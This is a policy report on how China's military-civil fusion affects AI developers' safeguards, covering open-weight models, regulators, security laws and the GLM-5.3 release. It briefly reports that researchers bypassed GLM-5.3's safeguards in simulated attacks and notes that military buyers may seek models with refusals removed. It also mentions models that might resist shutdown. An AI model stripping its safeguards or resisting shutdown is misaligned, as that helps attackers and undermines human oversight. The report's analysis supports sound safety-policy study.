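# How military-civil fusion shapes safety practices and oversight of Chinese AI developers

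## Military-civil fusion, Chinese AI developers and their safeguards

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of integrating its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), stand to gain most. The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China carries out the policy through Party commissions and security laws. AI falls within the policy's scope because China's most capable general-purpose models come largely from companies whose main business is civilian.

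Those companies also apply safeguards to keep their models from doing harm, and closer ties with the armed forces could plausibly strengthen or weaken those safeguards. Which effect does military-civil fusion have on Chinese developers, and what does that mean for international agreements on AI safety?

### From Deng to Xi

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the term. Stone (2021) traces the vocabulary back to the 1940s and 1950s in *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a reference guide for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. By then Mao Zedong was already urging defence plants to build production lines that could serve both the military and civilian sectors.

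Most accounts of the modern policy start in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced what English-language writers call civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*). According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Deng encouraged military-linked state companies to make civilian and dual-use products to help the economy and make the defence sector more efficient. The benefit therefore ran mainly from the military side to the civilian one. Civilian goods rose from 8 per cent of state defence companies' output in 1978 to 70 per cent in 1998, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *A Revolutionary Evolution*. Jiang Zemin, who led the country in the 1990s, began to redirect the benefit towards the military under the slogan of "locating military potential in civilian capabilities", though he still put economic growth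 first.

Hu Jintao introduced the present name in his report to the 2007 Party Congress, where he called for a distinctively Chinese form of "military-civilian fusion". CSIS's *China’s Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* identifies this as the first authoritative use of the phrase as a guiding principle. The Chinese term changed from *jiehe* (combination) to *ronghe* (fusion), a distinction Chinese strategists consider important. Stone quotes an aero-engine executive, Xiang Qiao, who compared the older word to a mechanical merger and the newer one to a chemical reaction. The policy also grew in scope, and Jiang Luming, a prominent theorist of it, counts the education system, emergency management and emerging fields such as AI among the civilian areas to be fused.

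Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. CSIS counted ten references to it in the Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020, up from four in the previous plan. Xi also set an end goal for fusion, an "integrated national strategic system". Tai Ming Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, describes this as a process in which civilian, security and military bodies gradually converge and pool resources for national goals. Xi first used the term in 2017, but it stayed obscure for years. Cheung found fewer than 20 mentions a year in major Chinese media and on the defence ministry's website between 2017 and 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi raised it in a speech to military delegates.

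Scholars differ on how the two labels relate. Cheung calls the new system a bolder successor to military-civil fusion, while McFaul and colleagues treat it as what fusion is meant to create. The difference matters little for most purposes, because the Party commission that Xi set up to run fusion also oversees the newer programme.

The older phrase, "military-civil fusion", has nearly vanished from public view. Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and the outlines of the two most recent Five-Year Plans, issued in 2021 and 2026, omit it. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons unclear, but Cheung writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019 because foreign criticism had become damaging. An essay in The Diplomat, *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), makes the fullest case for concealment. The Party's charter still lists the strategy, provincial fusion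 offices still operate, and a naval research laboratory in Qingdao with "military-civil fusion" in its name continued its work under a blander one. This is good evidence that the policy continues. The motive for dropping the term still has to be inferred, though the inference is not difficult.

The 2026 five-year plan has a chapter on military-civilian coordination, which Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, interprets as military-civil fusion in all but name. The chapter includes "green channels" to speed civilian technology into military use. Tang takes the need for these channels as a sign that years of reform have moved slowly and that the defence supply chain still shuts out many civilian firms. Military-civil fusion therefore remains a goal that has not been fully achieved, and how closely any particular AI company is tied to the military has to be judged from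 evidence about that company.

### Three groups of companies

News reports about "Chinese AI companies" working for the PLA can refer to quite different businesses.

State-owned defence companies make up China's traditional arms industry. China Electronics Technology Group makes military radars, drones and command systems, and has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. Norinco makes ground weapons and vehicles. These companies put AI into weapons because the armed forces are their core customer, and military-civil fusion is not needed to explain it.

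Many integrators and specialised vendors work around them. An integrator installs and adapts someone else's model for a customer such as a military unit. A specialised vendor sells its own narrower product, such as Chengdu JOUAV's drones or PIESAT's satellite-data software and combat simulations. Most of these firms are young and small. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call any supplier that does not report state ownership a "nontraditional vendor". Such vendors make up close to three-quarters of the repeat suppliers in their study of military AI contracts. The label depends on what companies disclose about themselves, and the researchers warn that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

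The leading model developers train the general-purpose models on which other companies build. They include the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Training these models takes large computing clusters and scarce research staff, which a regional IT contractor does not have. These developers' safety practices matter most because a weakness in one of their models passes to every product built on it.

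A single weapon can involve all of these businesses, which is one reason people confuse them. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support work on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. CTech's *China’s next-generation weapons* describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". DroneXL (2025), drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that another company, Landship Information Technology, fits AI systems into military vehicles, including Norinco's. Landship's researchers wrote that their DeepSeek-based technology, running on Huawei chips, could rapidly identify targets in satellite images. So Norinco, a state company, builds the vehicles, Landship adapts the software, and DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, trained the underlying model. This does not establish that DeepSeek took part in the work or knew about it.

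Contract data need the same care. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, report that private firms, rather than state-owned ones, won most of the PLA's contracts for tools that use DeepSeek. These firms include Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person IT business in China's coal belt. Sources disagree about the work this firm does. Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push*, credits it with some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek integration contracts, whereas Cheung and Lau describe its defence contracts as purchases of AI hardware.

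These groups overlap because they are based on a company's role in a given deal, and a company can have more than one role. The vendor with the most contracts in the Georgetown study, iFlytek Digital, was until 2021 a subsidiary of iFlytek, a well-known speech-recognition and translation company, and iFlytek executives still backed its new owners after the sale. A large developer could also sell to the armed forces through an affiliate or act as an integrator itself.

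### Open-weight models

Contractors can build on DeepSeek's models without the company's help because it publishes the weights. These are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that a model uses to turn an input into a useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers reach the model only through an app or an API, which allows their software to send requests to those servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Fully open-source models, whose developers also release the code and training data, are rarer. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) notes that most models described as "open" are only open-weight.

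To use a closed model, a military unit must send its requests to the developer's servers or persuade the developer to install a private copy. Either way, the developer has some chance to ask who the customer is. With an open-weight model, an integrator downloads the files from a public website, copies them to a server inside the unit's network, and connects them to the unit's software. The integrator can also train the model further on military data. The developer gets no payment or notice, and the system can run without any outside connection.

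*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes a drift towards looser licences among Chinese developers. DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but released R1 the next month under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. Alibaba also loosened its terms between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. These choices had ordinary commercial and scientific motives, such as winning users and standing in the research community, and they benefited foreign start-ups as much as the Chinese military. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under competitive pressure.

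In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province published a tender request for a cyber-warfare training system that had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Any competent contractor could bid. Sun argues that because free models give every contractor the same model, the advantage now goes to whoever can customise it and deliver a working system fastest.

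Open release also hides a model's use from researchers. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source shows everywhere open models run, because anyone with the hardware can run one. Finding a DeepSeek model in a PLA system is therefore weak evidence about the company's relations with the PLA. Nor does the absence of a contract provide strong evidence that the PLA doesn't use DeepSeek's models.

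### What a developer can do about safety

A developer-level safeguard is a measure that the maker of a model controls and carries out. This includes tests that a company runs on its chatbot because a regulator ordered them. It excludes a military unit's own trials of a finished weapon and any rule that an officer must approve each strike.

Seven kinds matter here, and publishing the weights affects them very differently.

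| Safeguard | What the developer does | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Probes the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour while it is still in-house | The findings hold for the original, and may not hold for altered copies |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline certain requests | The habit travels with the weights, but further training can remove it |
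| Terms of use | Forbids some uses in a licence or user agreement | The developer can seldom see a breach |
| Monitoring | Watches use of its own service and cuts off abusers | Private copies are out of reach |
| Published results | Reports what its tests found | Readers can check the claims themselves |
| Outside evaluation | Gives independent testers access | Testers no longer need permission |
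| Withholding a model | Delays a release, restricts it or cancels it | The developer cannot take that version back |

A developer that releases a model openly therefore gives up most of its control over users and makes its work easier to inspect. Inspection is useful because many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their makers' own reports, according to a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. The decisions a company makes before release also matter more for an open model than for a closed one, since the company can decide little afterwards.

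A small experiment shows that refusal training can shape a model's answers even outside its developer's own app. In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock answers about the government's good work and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also praised official policy. Colville used the DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, an outside service, rather than through DeepSeek's app.

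### Two meanings of one word

The Uyghur question also shows that a Chinese "safety" measure can differ greatly from what an English reader expects. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In a Chinese law, standard or company statement, "AI *anquan*" may mean controlling political content, protecting systems and data from attack, or preventing loss of control, where an AI system acts outside effective human direction and nobody can readily stop it. It often means several of these at once, and a translator has to choose an English word.

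In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read it as showing a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville disagrees, pointing to a standard that China's internet regulator issued three months later with input from ten of the signatories. The standard lists 31 main risks for developers to address, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Its accompanying sample test questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

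Colville is right about the order of priorities in that standard, but the signatories may have meant more than political control when they promised to test their models. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, finds that Chinese policy documents have begun to use *anquan* for existential risks as well. Because the term can cover both, a company can truthfully report running thousands of *anquan* tests without ever having checked whether its model would help plan a cyberattack or resist being shut down.

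## Arguments that state integration helps or harms safeguards

Pressure from regulators, customers and competitors influences whether a Chinese developer looks for such dangers. Military-civil fusion could change all of these pressures, and analysts disagree about whether the changes would help or harm safeguards. Most of these analysts were writing about related subjects, such as cybersecurity law, export controls or Party politics, so applying their arguments to a company's own testing often requires inference.

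### How integration could strengthen safeguards

A government that can stop a share sale can also order a developer to test a model and delay its release if the results are bad. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Beijing used its power over technology companies between 2020 and 2022. The government suspended the payments company Ant Group's stock-market debut at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing firm Didi right after it listed in the US. More recently, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing wants the kind of say over dangerous models that Washington already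 has (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026).

Whether Beijing would use this power for safety is less certain. Singer and Sheehan find that it tightens control when it believes China is technologically strong and loosens control when it believes China is behind. In April 2023, when ChatGPT was far ahead of any Chinese model, the internet regulator drafted rules requiring all training data and output to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars objected, Baidu lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the final version. It might give way again if testing for cyberattack skills threatened to make Chinese companies fall behind. Civilian bodies also hold most of these powers, and would have them even if the PLA never bought any software. Strict regulation would therefore be weak evidence that military-civil fusion helps safeguards.

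Party leaders may want controllable models for their own reasons. The Party works hard to ensure that no organisation in China acts outside its direction, so an AI system that did so ought to alarm them. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw concern about extreme AI risks spreading from elite scientists to top policy circles. Matt Sheehan told the China Media Project that two years earlier people had raised the subject mainly in private. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

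That fear is far from an instruction that developers must follow. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, began his September list of six major AI risks with threats to political and ideological security, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A Party with those priorities could demand a great deal of testing and direct most of it at political content.

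Soldiers can die if targeting software fails in battle, so the PLA has a practical reason to want proof that a system works before buying it. Suppliers would then pass that demand on to the developer, and civilian users would benefit from the extra testing. But such proof is hard to get. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes how a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe could perform badly in the tropics. Testers might not foresee the failure because the model's workings are partly opaque.

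A demanding military buyer could also ask for the wrong kind of reliability. To a soldier, a reliable model does what the user wants. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and an officer planning a strike would probably consider a refusal a defect.

The last argument that state integration helps safeguards is that it can bring public money. Good testing is expensive and mostly benefits people other than the company paying for it, so companies will tend to do too little. The state can fund the rest. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had begun building a benchmark for model safety, partly because of concerns about data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Both are real problems, but a model could do well on both and still be able to break into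 a power grid.

### How integration could weaken safeguards

The Chinese state regulates AI developers and also uses their products through the PLA and the intelligence services. A regulator who learns that a model has a dangerous ability should want the developer to remove it or restrict access to it, but a military customer may prefer to keep it.

Software security offers a precedent. Hackers break into computers by exploiting flaws in code, which are most useful to them before anyone has fixed them. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the ministry shares these reports with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and Beijing TopSec, a PLA contractor with a known connection to the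 hack of the American insurer Anthem. Officials can defend the reporting rule as a safety measure, but it also helps professional hackers.

The 2021 rules concern software flaws and don't oblige developers to hand over AI models, so they are only an analogy here. The agencies involved also sometimes hinder each other's work. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's own database published fewer flaws after the rules took effect. Still, the precedent shows why it matters whether a regulator can act against the wishes of other parts of the state. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on AI treaties, uses Chinese cases from finance, energy and technology to question whether national regulators would have that independence.

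Secrecy could weaken safeguards even if every official meant well. When a laboratory takes on classified work, its researchers can publish less and collaborate less with outsiders, a risk that Simmons-Edler and colleagues see in every country that builds military AI. If civilian rules also exempt the work, no outside body checks it, and other users of the same model may not learn about faults found in military trials. The argument is weaker for the public version, which still has to pass the civilian tests. Secrecy could still harm that version if the developer moves its best safety staff to the secret project or keeps the lessons there.

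A developer with misgivings could try to turn the PLA away, but it might not succeed. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says bluntly that the Party allows no rival centres of power in China and uses AI to pursue its own political aims. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues more cautiously that the more a country subordinates private firms to state goals, the more easily its government can press them to divert technology to military use. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes how the PLA's cyber branch of the time could mobilise civilian data centres and militias of technical staff from private firms.

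These accounts describe what the state could do, but they don't establish that it has forced a leading model developer to do anything. Baidu's success in 2023 suggests that large companies have some room to bargain. The state also may not need to compel a company that wants the contract.

Rivalry with the United States could push everyone to move faster. Kot warns that competitive pressure might lead states to field untested AI weapons, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that governments unsure how much AI will matter in war may overestimate its importance to avoid investing too little. Caution then looks like a concession, and Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing regards calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. But Chinese developers would compete with American ones, and each other, for customers even without military-civil fusion.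 Blaming the policy would require evidence that firms with military business cut more corners than firms without it.

Fusion may also harm safeguards by leading to US restrictions. Kot argues that it makes China's civilian technology harder for foreign governments to tell from its military technology, and that the United States has responded with broader restrictions. One of these is the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Foreign researchers may then avoid the listed companies, whose safety teams would lose access to ideas and criticism. Something like this has happened in software security. Cary and Del Rosso cite an earlier study by their own institution, the Atlantic Council, which found that firms reported significantly fewer flaws after being listed.

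But Beijing also isolates its researchers, so much of the separation would remain even if Washington lifted every sanction. Staff doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The 2021 rules also generally forbid disclosing flaws to foreign entities, as Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes.

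### Why integration might change little

Military ties may instead have little effect on safeguards either way. The parts of this argument come mostly from writers making other points.

If a PLA contractor can download an open-weight model without the developer's knowledge, the armed forces have no need to pressure the developer, and the developer has no military customer to please. Developers also have commercial reasons to release open weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which free weights and low prices attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Commercial motives can also explain the decision to keep models closed. A column by Thorbecke (2026) in the Taipei Times presents Alibaba's decision to close its most advanced models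 as a way to escape a price war, and notes that ByteDance has always kept its models closed. Companies that open or close models for business reasons may well decide how much to spend on testing for business reasons too.

Developers' accounts lend this view some support. At a major AI conference in Shanghai, Chinese laboratory leaders said the government had not pressured them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). However, Xi gave the keynote, which may have discouraged executives from criticizing the government. That same month, Reuters reported the talks on limiting foreign access. Commercial and state motives are also hard to separate in China, because the commission treats open release as both a national strategy and a way to win customers.

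### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is about to release a coding model. In final tests, staff discover that it is unusually good at finding software flaws and has found hundreds of previously unknown ones in operating systems that millions of people use. The model would help programmers repair those systems, but it would also help criminals break into them. The laboratory has to decide what to do with the flaws and the model.

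If integration strengthens safeguards, a developer's managers would tell a regulator about the model, and the regulator would delay its release and bring in state experts to test it. Software makers, hospitals and power companies would get access first so that they could fix their systems. Officials have a selfish reason to insist on this process, because foreign hackers could use a public model to attack China. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two ministries proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws and banning exports of those that write malicious code.

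Integration could weaken safeguards through the rules that require companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours. Garrigues' *China sets new rules* interprets them as applying to nearly any company that runs a network, and they seem to cover flaws in other companies' products as well. In 2021 regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba didn't make. An AI laboratory that found hundreds of flaws would therefore probably have to report them, and intelligence officers may see them before the software makers have fixed any.

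The officers may then ask for the model that found the vulnerabilities. The PLA is an obvious customer. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* reports that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won China's first automated hacking contest in 2017, and that the military began running its own contests two years later. If the laboratory agrees to supply a private copy that does not refuse requests, the work would be secret, and the engineers doing it would no longer be improving the safeguards on the public version.

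If state integration changes little, the military does not contact the laboratory, and managers decide how to release a model based on their competitors and finances. They publish the weights if they need popularity among programmers, or sell access if they need revenue. If they publish the weights, a PLA contractor downloads the model on the same day as everyone else. This view has difficulty accounting for cases where the military wants a model before its release, or wants one that the laboratory has decided to withhold, because it then has to deal with the laboratory directly.

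In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for about two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before. The delay shows that a developer can at least postpone a release.

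Other details fit the other two views. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Qi An Xin was among the security companies that helped Z.ai test the model. Qi An Xin runs a centre for military-civil fusion in cybersecurity, and Cary and Del Rosso list it among the firms that receive data from the national flaw database. These ties give the PLA a possible route to the test findings, but they don't show that the PLA used it. Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in most of their simulated attacks.

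The release of the weights would still have mattered under the proposed export rules. The rules exempt remote use through an app or API and technology that a developer has already made public. A laboratory that expects such rules therefore has a reason to publish early.

### Four tests

The three views predict different things about what developers, buyers and regulators do, and evidence can bear on four of those predictions.

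| Test | Integration strengthens safeguards if... | Integration weakens safeguards if... | Integration changes little if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer refuse a military user or withhold a model? | Officials back a developer that withholds a risky model, even from the PLA | Officials force a developer to supply the PLA, or punish it for refusing | The PLA relies on public weights and seldom asks developers for anything |
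| Do military buyers ask for safety evidence? | Buyers demand test results, and the demand reaches the developer | Buyers reward speed, or ask suppliers to remove refusals | Buyers ask the integrator about the finished system and leave the developer out |
| Do civilian rules reach military use? | Military versions must pass the civilian tests or stricter ones | Military work is exempt, and developers do risky work under the exemption | Military work is exempt, but developers treat their public models no differently |
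| Do firms closer to the military test and disclose less? | They test and disclose more than similar firms | They test and disclose less than similar firms | Size and business model explain the differences |

If no Chinese developer has publicly refused to work with the PLA, that is weak evidence about whether developers can refuse, because they may not have dared to or the PLA may never have asked. A documented refusal that went unpunished would be much stronger evidence, as would a documented order to supply a model. Published tender requests are similarly limited as evidence, because the most sensitive purchases are secret and may have stricter requirements or none.

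Comparing firms with different degrees of military ties comes closest to isolating the effect of those ties, since all of the firms are subject to the same Party and civilian regulators. The firms need to be otherwise similar, because a large company like Alibaba can afford more testing than a start-up and is also more likely to sell to the government. Low disclosure across the industry makes any difference harder to detect. Nine leading developers published safety results for only 31 of 857 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and a company that publishes nothing may still have tested in private.

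## What studies of institutions and law show about state power over developers

A Chinese developer's ability to refuse a military customer or withhold a risky model depends on which officials have authority over the developer, what the law lets them demand, and how often they insist. Statutes and military standards are fairly clear about who has authority and what they can demand. How often officials insist is harder to establish, and most of the evidence on this predates today's AI models.

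### Who runs the policy

Xi Jinping directs military-civil fusion through the Central Integrated Military and Civilian Development Commission, a Party body he set up in January 2017 and chairs. Premier Li Qiang is a deputy, and the commission's office handles daily business. Before 2017, several committees divided the work, including one for weapons production, one for outsourcing the armed forces' support services and one for training officers at civilian universities.

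Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, quotes a PLA scholar who says the commission is responsible for designing, coordinating and supervising Xi's newer programme, the integrated national strategic system. Cheung adds that the programme is opaque and still at an early stage. As a planner, the commission can press ministries and provinces to open up to private suppliers, but other bodies do the buying and licensing.

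The Equipment Development Department, which reports to the Central Military Commission, is the buyer. It oversees contracts and issues the quality standard that suppliers must meet. Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post that, in one round of opening up to private companies, the department released information on more than 2,000 projects, with work on offer worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million). Corruption has troubled military procurement, and Cheung writes that Xi's campaign against it has removed hundreds of generals across the armed forces.

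The defence-industry regulator, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, is a civilian agency that licenses companies to develop and make weapons. A developer with only civilian products may have little to do with any of these three bodies.

### How an AI company becomes a military supplier

Suppose a private company in Beijing wants to sell the PLA a model that summarises intelligence reports. *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 government document available in English from CSET, describes four checks on such a company, covering secrecy, quality, a licence to work on weapons, and fitness as a contractor. Which checks apply depends on how sensitive the contract is. The document describes the reviews as cumbersome and the approval cycles as long. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reports that the barriers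 have since come down, so a newcomer today may face fewer separate reviews.

A company seeking classified work would probably apply for clearance first, because it can't read classified requirements without it. To qualify under the State Council's *Regulations for Implementing the State Secrets Law* (2024), it must have existed in China for at least a year, with no criminal record and no leak in the past year. Only Chinese citizens may do the classified work, unless the state makes an exception. A cleared company may not subcontract classified work to a firm that lacks clearance.

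Consultants coach applicants through this process. The Beijing Military-Civil Fusion Collaborative Innovation Association's *Specification for Consultation Service* (2022) tells consultants to find out how much of the company foreigners own, and whether its directors, managers and project staff hold foreign residence rights or have married someone from outside the mainland. The consultants then help to fit out secure rooms, sort the secrecy files under 25 headings and run a mock exam in which at least 80 per cent of the results should be good. These measures guard against leaks and spies but do not address what the model itself might do.

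The quality check is more closely related to safety. The Equipment Development Department's *Quality Management System Requirements* (GJB 9001C, 2017) adds military requirements to the international quality standard ISO 9001, on the grounds that equipment quality affects the outcome of wars and soldiers' lives. The company must document how it designs and tests its software and decide how independent the testers should be. It needs the customer's consent for any test plan the customer cares about, and it must run the formal qualification tests at an institution the customer accepts.

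When a serious fault occurs, the standard requires the supplier to locate it, explain its mechanism, reproduce it, show that the fix works and look for similar faults elsewhere. An engineer can usually do that with a cracked bracket or a bad line of code, but a language model may answer a question wrongly once and correctly the next time, and its developers often can't say why. Strictly applied, the rule would keep many models out of important equipment, or force suppliers to learn far more about how the models work. But the customer can agree to an emergency release before all the checks are complete, provided that the supplier can recall the product.

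Safety in this standard means conventional engineering safety, and no clause deals with AI specifically. A supplier could meet every requirement without testing whether its model helps with cyberattacks or resists being shut down.

Military demands could still reach a model's developer through the rules on purchased components. A military supplier must assess its own suppliers and require them to report quality problems. When it buys software that isn't off the shelf, it must also supervise the software's development. But an open-weight model from a public website would probably count as off-the-shelf software, and its developer has signed no contract and has no duty to report problems. The integrator alone would be responsible for the finished system.

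The licence applies to advanced weapons systems, so a seller of office software may not need it. According to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, about 1,000 private companies held it in 2016. When they wrote, any foreign investor, even one from Hong Kong or Macau, disqualified a company from the licences needed for a full part in military work. Kania and Laskai expected this rule to exclude many of China's leading technology companies. Officials might make exceptions for especially valuable firms, and the consultants' interest in the size of a foreign stake suggests that by 2022 a small one did not always disqualify a company. Still, the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty.

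The contractor review covers the whole company, including its technical ability, finances and reputation. If the company later develops equipment for the PLA, it also comes under research rules that took effect in March 2025. These govern quality control, acceptance procedures, safety and confidentiality, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

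A growing number of companies find defence work worth the trouble. Xinmin Weekly cites a brokerage's count of listed private companies in the field, which rose from 25 in 2014 to 143 in 2024. Some have moved from supplying parts to running whole projects. But companies have to apply for clearance to do classified weapons work, so a reluctant developer can quietly stay out of it by not applying.

### What the law can demand

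CNAS found no law requiring companies in China to share their technology with the military, although Mike Pence, as US vice-president, said they must do so "by law and presidential fiat". What the investor Peter Thiel had cited as a constitutional amendment was in fact the Communist Party's charter, which binds only Party members and lists military-civil fusion as one of several strategies for them to carry out. China's legislature started work on a fusion law and had a draft by late 2018, but the draft then made little progress. Chinese experts complained that the policy lacked legal standing.

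China does have several broad security laws that could reach a developer.

| Law | What it requires | Where its reach is limited or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Law (2015) | Companies, citizens and others have "duties and obligations to safeguard national security" (Article 11) | It mentions no duty to hand over technology |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and keep its secrets (Article 7) | It covers intelligence work, which is narrower than everything the PLA does, but it doesn't limit the kind of help |
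| National Defence Law (1997, since revised) | Anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations" is legally liable (Article 9 of the 1997 text) | The article doesn't define the obligations |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Owners must accept the requisition of civilian resources | It applies once the state has ordered a mobilisation, and it was written with physical property in mind |
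| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations must cooperate when police and state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations | It leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission |

The National Intelligence Law probably gives officials their strongest legal basis for making demands of developers in peacetime. An intelligence officer who wanted an unreleased model that finds software flaws could call the request support for intelligence work, and the company would struggle to dispute that. The duty of secrecy would discourage it from telling anyone. An army unit that wanted a better logistics program would have a weaker claim under the same article.

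CNAS concludes that officials could stretch such laws to cover military technology, but that the laws are poorly suited to running military-civil fusion day to day. Chinese rules can be much more specific. For example, the State Council's secrecy regulations require network operators to cooperate with leak investigations and set fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000) for serious failures. CNAS found no comparably specific rule requiring companies to transfer technology to the PLA.

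The Data Security Law makes an exception for military data and lets the armed forces set the rules for it. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *Provisions on Classifying State Secrets* (2025) likewise let the Central Military Commission define which military matters are secret. If a PLA trial exposed a dangerous fault in a model, the military could therefore decide whether to tell the civilian regulator or the public using the same model. This supports the argument that secrecy could weaken safeguards, although it shows only that the military could withhold the information.

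Companies have sometimes resisted even direct requests from officials. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then supplied it as paper printouts, which were harder to use. Alibaba and Tencent at first refused to give the central bank customer data for a credit-scoring programme. CNAS cites both as examples of companies stalling when an order conflicts with their commercial interests.

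All of those requests came from civilian agencies, and companies might respond faster to the military. The examples also predate most of Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which executives today would consider before stalling.

### Pressure without orders

Officials can also influence a company through its managers, owners, suppliers and staff. Many private technology companies have an internal Party committee, and these committees have become more assertive under Xi. But the studies that CNAS cites found that even state-owned companies don't always follow Party orders, and often comply only symbolically when they do. Among private companies, the political connections of the chief executive or the board mattered most. Knowing that a developer has a Party committee is therefore little help in predicting whether it would do what the PLA wanted.

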